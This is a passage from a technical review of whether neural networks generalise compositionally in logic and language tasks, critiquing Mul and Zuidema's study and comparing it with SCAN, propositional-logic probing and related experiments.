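Mul and Zuidema conclude that a "memorize-and-interpolate" strategy cannot explain their results. A network using this strategy would store its training examples and generalise only to inputs that closely resemble them. Mul and Zuidema reject the idea that new words work simply because their vectors are close to those of the words they replace. The vector for "detest" is slightly closer to "hate" than the vector for "adore" is to "love", yet replacing "hate" with "detest" halved the accuracy, while replacing "love" with "adore" barely lowered it. They also found no correlation between distance and accuracy among the ontological twins. They argue that when a replacement succeeds, the GRU must have recognised some non-trivial property of the new vector.

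The comparison between "detest" and "adore" shows that cosine distance from the old word cannot predict accuracy by itself. The GRU takes weighted sums of the 50 numbers in a word's vector rather than computing this distance, so equally large changes to the vector can have very different effects depending on their direction. Even simple interpolation depends on whether the new vector is closer to the old word's than to those of other words in the vocabulary. "Detest" may resemble "fear" or another verb as much as it resembles "hate", in which case the GRU would often treat it as the wrong verb. Neither text gives these distances.

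The twins also fit the similarity account better than Mul and Zuidema suggest. For replacements of "Germans", accuracy falls from 96.3% to 78.3% to 62.9% as the distance grows. For "Romans", the closest replacement does best and the other two tie. The pattern is less regular for "children", but "linguists", by far the most distant replacement, has the lowest score. Comparing distances across different old words obscures this pattern, because each old word has different neighbours. Mul and Zuidema propose instead that accuracy falls with the geographical distance between the nationalities. But Poland and the Netherlands both border Germany, and the scores for their nationalities differ by 18 points.

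There are too few replacements to establish either pattern. All the scores also come from one network, chosen for its high accuracy on the original words. Five networks that agree on the training words could give quite different results on new vectors, and some might have done well on "detest". Testing all five would have shown how much of the difference between words is due to chance.

A more basic problem is that GloVe supplies much of the knowledge the tests are meant to examine. Its vectors for "Venetians" and "Romans" are already close together before the GRU processes either word, so the GRU could succeed by treating "Venetians" as a slightly altered "Romans". The GRU trained on only five nouns, or five points in a 50-dimensional space, which is very little from which to learn how GloVe vectors reflect that one group includes another. If it had learned this, a change of subject should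 have hurt its performance less.

Mul and Zuidema point out that 56% to 59% is still far above chance for seven relations, but this doesn't show that the GRU got anything useful from the unfamiliar nouns. It could still use the familiar verbs, the quantifiers and the positions of "not", which often narrow down the answer. To tell whether the nouns helped, one would need the score of a network trained and tested on the same sentences with every noun hidden.

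The tests rule out a cruder form of memorising, in which the network stores whole sentences and depends on the exact vectors of their words. The GRU kept most of its accuracy when all five nouns were replaced with similar ones, so what it had learned about "all", "some" and "not" still worked with somewhat different nouns. This is compatible with interpolation between words, because a network could treat a new noun like the most similar old one and then combine it with the rest of the sentence by a general rule. Mul and Zuidema treat interpolation and composition as rival explanations, but the same network could use both.

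### Stricter tests

One way to test new words without the information GloVe provides about them is to give them random vectors and ask only questions whose answers don't depend on their meaning. For example, exactly one of "all blickets wug" and "some blickets don't wug" is true, whatever "blickets" and "wug" mean. Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020) ran this test in *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, using the same seven relations as Mul. Their training set had about 52,000 pairs and used 240 nouns and verbs, compared with nine in Mul's.

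A GRU that read each sentence in both directions scored 95% on new pairs with familiar words. On pairs that contained unfamiliar words but could be solved by logic alone, it scored between 88% and 100% for six of the relations but only 56% for negation. With about nine times as much training data, its score for negation rose to 84%. Of the negation pairs it answered correctly after training on the smaller dataset, it got only 63% right when the two sentences were swapped, although swapping them cannot change whether they negate each other. So a network can apply much of what it has learned about quantifiers and "not" to unfamiliar words, but less reliably than to familiar ones.

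Another approach tests familiar words in combinations withheld from training. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (2020), the models were trained on how two words are related and on other words under negation, but were given these two under negation only at test time. The design is meant to make unsystematic models, such as simple lookup tables, fail. One could do the same in Mul's language, without pretrained embeddings, by excluding "not Romans" from training and then testing on sentences that contain it.

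Geiger, Cases and colleagues (2019) took this idea further in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They call a test fair if the training data include every step of the reasoning with every possible input, so that a simple rule-building program can learn the task perfectly. Their hardest training set met this condition with as little repetition as possible. Like Mul's, their sentences had two quantifiers and optional negation, but they also had adjectives and adverbs, and there were only three possible answers.

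Geiger and colleagues tested an LSTM that turned each sentence into one vector before comparing the two. It got 98.4% of the training pairs right and 52.5% of the test pairs. A tree-shaped network that processed the two sentences together got 90.3% of the test pairs right. The LSTM improved when they added enough repetition for memorising to work. They attribute its failure to the separate sentence vectors, which prevent the network from comparing the sentences part by part. Mul and Zuidema's Siamese networks have the same limitation, and their training data repeat each half of a sentence hundreds of times.

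## Zuidema's wider case on what neural networks can learn

Before the paper with Mul, Zuidema had asked the same question about another kind of network. In *Can neural networks learn logical reasoning?* (2017), Veldhoen and Zuidema wrote that the question "deserves a nuanced, graded answer rather than a binary one". They treated reasoning as a matter of generalisation, so the task is to find out which generalisations a particular network has and has not learned.

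Theory does little to settle what neural networks can learn. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, note that recurrent networks can in principle compute anything a computer can. But the proofs assume unrealistic numerical precision, and training may never find a solution that exists in theory. Zuidema and his colleagues therefore rely on experiments. They train small networks on artificial tasks with a known rule, then look inside the networks or test them on cases where following the rule and merely imitating it would give different answers.

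### Local rules in a tree-shaped network

Veldhoen and Zuidema retrained the simplest of Bowman and colleagues' tree-shaped networks on the original data and got 98.9% to 99.5% of the held-out pairs right. When they reduced the vectors of all 800 sentences to two dimensions, the sentences clustered by quantifier, and negating the verb often moved a sentence within its cluster in a regular way.

The logical relations were less orderly, and each corresponded to several different patterns. If the network had learned a single notion of entailment, the vectors of entailing pairs might differ in a similar way each time. Veldhoen and Zuidema suspected that it had instead learned many local rules, such as one for pairs that begin with "all" and "some". Such rules would be enough to pass the test, because nearly every test pair closely resembled a training pair. For example, the answer for "all warthogs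 walk" and "some mammals move" also applies to "all turtles walk" and "some reptiles move".

Natural logic misses equivalences such as the one between "all warthogs walk" and "no warthogs not walk", so the only equivalent pairs in the data were identical sentences. As a harder test, Veldhoen and Zuidema wrote out 160 pairs of the missing kind, and the networks recognised them as equivalent no more often than chance. They concluded that the networks generalised across nouns and verbs but had learned the quantifiers case by case.

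This answer is more sceptical than the 2019 one, but the test was severe, because a network that had learned "equivalent means identical" would have fitted the training data perfectly. Mul later found that many of the labels were also wrong, which may explain some of the disorder among the relations. Mul's theorem provers can derive the missing equivalences, so the 2019 training data could include them. The high scores of 2019 therefore show that networks can learn such cases from examples, but not whether they would work them out from the meanings of "all", "some" and "not".

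### How a GRU does arithmetic

Hupkes and colleagues studied a task with deeper nesting than Mul's language. They trained networks to evaluate expressions such as "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )", built from the whole numbers between −10 and 10. The training data had expressions with one, two, four, five and seven numbers, with 3,000 for each length, and the tests covered every length up to nine.

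Six of eight tree-shaped networks correctly identified the larger of two expressions, or that they were equal, in 98% to 99% of cases. The other two did no better than chance. Recurrent networks had to give the value itself, which is harder, and received the brackets only as extra symbols, so an expression with nine numbers was 33 symbols long. Most of the 20 GRUs still handled the unseen lengths, with errors that grew slowly as expressions got longer. It was unclear whether the SRNs had learned anything about the structure. The training lengths had gaps, like those in Mul's more successful length experiment, so the result is compatible with Mul's idea that gaps help, but it does not test the idea because Hupkes and colleagues report no training set without gaps.

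They then asked how the best GRU evaluated the expressions, and compared two procedures. In the expression (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), a recursive procedure solves the innermost bracket first, so after reading the 3 it holds −1 and has the 5 stored. A cumulative procedure keeps a running total. Because of the minus before the bracket, it adds the 3 instead of subtracting it, so at the same point it holds 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

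Hupkes and colleagues trained diagnostic classifiers to read each of these values off the GRU's hidden vectors. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative values and only 0.52 with the recursive ones. This is better evidence than most of Mul's classifiers provide, because it compares two complete procedures. But the classifiers did badly on expressions whose brackets all open to the right, such as (5 − (2 − (3 − 1))), which a running total should handle easily. The GRU itself also did much worse on them. It seems to have learned a good approximation that works better for some structures than for others.

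### The reply to Marcus

Zuidema's work with Raquel Alhama addresses Marcus's objection that networks cannot extend a rule to unfamiliar items. In 1999, Marcus and three colleagues played seven-month-old infants syllables in a pattern such as "le di le". The infants then listened differently to new syllables that kept the pattern, as in "ba po ba", than to new syllables that broke it, as in "ba po po". A simple recurrent network failed to distinguish the two, and Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants must use rules with variables.

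Alhama and Zuidema (2019), in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, examined twelve models of this experiment, eleven of them neural networks. They agree with Marcus on several points, including that three of the networks had a built-in repetition detector and another was trained on explicit feedback that the infants never had. They also accept that a standard network can generalise to a new item only if its features occurred in training. Mitchell and Bowers (2021) later cited them alongside Marcus for this view. Mul and Zuidema's word tests met this condition, since GloVe gives "Venetians" and "Romans" similar numbers.

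Alhama and Zuidema deny that rule-like behaviour implies symbols inside the system. When Marcus objected that one network's training signal followed a symbolic rule ("if the syllables match, answer 1"), they replied that training on such a signal does not put the rule into the network. They also think the infant data prove less than Marcus supposed, because a difference in attention shows that infants can tell the patterns apart, but not that they could predict the third syllable.

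In *Pre-Wiring and Pre-Training*, Alhama and Zuidema (2018) gave a recurrent network a "delay line", a chain of units that keeps each syllable available for several steps. They also trained it in 100 rounds, replacing a few syllables with new ones each time. With the delay line alone, the network often responded differently to "le di le" and "le di di" patterns, but it rarely predicted more than 12% of third syllables correctly for the first pattern or 20% for the second. The repeated training alone did no better. The network reached high accuracy on new syllables for both patterns only when the two methods were combined.

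So a network can learn the rule without a built-in operation for comparing syllables. However, the delay line performs part of the function that Marcus assigns to variables, and Alhama and Zuidema accept that their model could be seen as a compromise between the two sides. The syllables in their experiment also shared phonetic features, so the result does not refute Marcus's narrower claim about features that never occur in training. The network also needed many rounds of training on a pattern that the infants heard for two minutes.

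### Where recurrent networks failed

The sceptics' best-known evidence comes from Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). They built SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that a network must translate into actions. "Jump left", for example, becomes a left turn followed by a jump, and "twice" repeats whatever it applies to. They tried 180 versions of SRNs, GRUs and LSTMs. The table gives the best average accuracy in each test.

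| Training data | Test | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random 80% of commands | The other 20% | 99.8 |
| Commands needing up to 22 actions | Commands needing 24 to 48 | 20.8 |
| "Turn left" only by itself, other commands in full | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3 |
| "Jump" only by itself, other commands in full | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2 |

A person who knows "run", "run twice" and "jump" also understands "jump twice", so the last result looks like the failure that Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted. The networks did better on "turn left" because its action also appears in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left". They could also learn to combine "jump" with other words, but only from many examples. With eight combinations in the training data, accuracy on the others was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%.

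These results are compatible with Mul and Zuidema's because the tests differ. A SCAN network has to produce every action in the right order, whereas Mul and Zuidema's networks choose one of seven answers. SCAN commands, like Mul and Zuidema's sentences, have at most nine words, so in the SCAN length test mainly the output goes beyond the training range. Giving the best network the correct output length raised its score from 20.8% to 60.2%, which suggests that much of its error came from stopping too early.

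The word tests differ even more. Lake and Baroni tested whether the SCAN networks could discover a similarity between words from almost no evidence. The networks had to learn the vector for "jump" from a single command, and it ended up far from those for "run" and "walk". In Mul's tests, GloVe had already placed the new word near similar ones, so Mul and Zuidema tested whether a network can use a known similarity.

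Other researchers disputed what SCAN measures. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response, argues that success on it does not necessarily require strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni, with João Loula, then tested networks on new arrangements of familiar words in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018). According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), which Mul co-wrote, they found considerably more systematic behaviour there but still concluded that the networks do not learn compositionally.

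### Longer and shorter inferences

Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2024), in *Testing the limits of logical reasoning in neural and hybrid models*, distinguish two abilities that Mul's length tests do not separate. They call a network recursive if it can extend a pattern to longer cases, for example by adding "all c are d" to a chain that runs from a to c. They call it compositional if it can also work from longer cases to the shorter ones they contain. For example, a network that derives "all a are d" from a chain of three premises should be able to derive "all a are c" from the first two.

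Their task uses syllogisms, with sentences of the forms "every a is b", "no a is b", "some a is b" and "some a is not b". The network receives 78 premises and a possible conclusion, and must pick out the premises that prove the conclusion or indicate that none do. A conventional prover would then construct the proof, which is why the word "hybrid" is used. The task goes beyond Mul's, which has only a single premise.

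On a random split, four types of network averaged between 93.5% and 97.4% accuracy, but they did much worse on stricter tests. When the training data lacked short inferences, accuracy fell sharply as test inferences got further from the training lengths. When it lacked long ones, the networks still did well on inferences one step longer than any in training, but accuracy dropped quickly beyond that. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues also removed each of seven types of inference from the training data in turn. The networks scored close to zero on six of them, even though they had learned other types that could serve as steps.

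These findings support the suspicion that a network with a high average score may have learned only narrow rules. But each network appears to have trained on a single fixed set of premises, so it could do well by learning those particular facts. The study is therefore weak evidence about networks trained on varied premises.

### Operator combinations missing from training

Zuidema returned to logic with Anna Langedijk and Jaap Jumelet in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025). They carry out the plan Veldhoen and Zuidema announced in 2017 to leave whole classes of formulas out of the training data. They do not cite the 2019 study, but their results are directly relevant to it.

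The networks receive a formula and must produce a satisfying assignment, a choice of true or false for its variables that makes the whole formula true. For "not a, and (b or c)", a correct answer is "a false, b true", which leaves c open because its value makes no difference. The formulas have up to five variables and combine "not", "and", "or", "if and only if" and "xor" (exactly one of two parts is true). Most formulas have several correct answers, and Langedijk and colleagues accept any of them.

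Langedijk and colleagues took a million formulas from earlier work by Christopher Hahn and colleagues and first checked them for flaws, as Mul had done with Bowman's data. They found that the right-hand part of a formula was usually much larger than the left. A network trained on these data scored 94.5% on similar formulas but only 56.6% on their mirror images, although swapping the two sides of the operators in these formulas never changes the meaning. They therefore swapped the sides of half the subformulas at random before running the main experiments.

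All their networks use the same kind of decoder to write out the answer, but they differ in the encoder that reads the formula:

- A Transformer, the design behind most large language models, relates all the symbols to each other at once. One version numbers the symbols from left to right and another marks their places in the parse tree.
- A graph network links each symbol only to its neighbours in the parse tree.
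- An LSTM reads the symbols in order.

The networks have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters and trained on 800,000 formulas.

To test the networks on unseen combinations, Langedijk and colleagues made seven further training sets, each leaving out one combination. Where they could, they rewrote the affected formulas instead of deleting them. For example, "not (a or b)" became "not a, and not b", which has the same satisfying assignments. The networks still saw "not" and "or" in other settings, and the correct answers did not become harder.

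On the four combinations in which "not" did not apply to another operator, most networks did nearly as well as after full training. They could negate the variable b after seeing only the other variables negated, and apply "if and only if" to a negated part without having seen this in training. The main exception was the graph network, which scored 76% on formulas where "and" applied to "xor".

Negated operators were much harder. The first two columns of figures below give accuracy after training on all combinations. The last three show whether a network trained without a given combination solved a simple formula of that form.

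| Encoder | New formulas (%) | Longer formulas (%) | not (a or b) | not (a and b) | not (a xor b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, left to right | 94.1 | 66.2 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Transformer, tree places | 91.0 | 77.4 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Graph network | 87.0 | 72.3 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| LSTM | 89.7 | 74.7 | Wrong | Right | Right |

The left-to-right Transformer often behaved as if "not" were absent. Given "not (e and b)", it made both variables true, which is the answer to "e and b". The LSTM and the graph network made this error least often, but even they did worse on negated operators than on the other unseen combinations.

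The networks succeeded partly where guessing was easier. Three of the four possible assignments satisfy "not (a and b)", two satisfy "not (a xor b)", and only one satisfies "not (a or b)", which no network solved. A right answer to the first is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned negation. The number of examples may also matter, because a network trained without negated "or" has only three other operators from which to learn what "not" does to an operator. In SCAN, accuracy on "jump" rose steeply with the number of different combinations in training, so a language with more operators might give better results.

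The 2025 results support part of the 2019 claim. Small networks again handled many combinations they had never seen, and the LSTM coped better with negation than the standard Transformer, which fits Mul and Zuidema's confidence in gated recurrent networks. But the results also qualify the most important part of the claim. The variety in Mul's language comes from "not", yet in all the reported tests the networks had already trained on "not" in every position, including before both "all" and "some". An equivalent of the 2025 test would replace every "not some Romans fear" in the training data with "all Romans not fear", then test on "not some". Given the failures on "not (a or b)", and those of the tree-shaped networks in 2017, a high score would be far from certain.

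Langedijk and colleagues also think that researchers have seen both impressive generalisation and unexpected failures in large language models, and do not yet understand well enough how these models reason. They connect their results with mistakes over negation by models of the Llama-3 and GPT-4 families, which are now old. They suggest that Transformers may not acquire every kind of systematicity from next-word prediction alone, though results from networks of under two million parameters are weak evidence about much larger ones. Retraining a large model seven times with different gaps in its data would cost too much, so they propose finding small networks that resemble it internally and using those to predict how it generalises.

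### Logic and proof in late 2026

Neural systems can now do research-level logic. In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of propositional formula has a satisfying assignment, takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a proof checked by the program Lean. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found without human input. These results show that neural networks can do logic, but not how a given network generalises from given data. The systems have presumably been trained on many examples of "not" combined with every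 operator.
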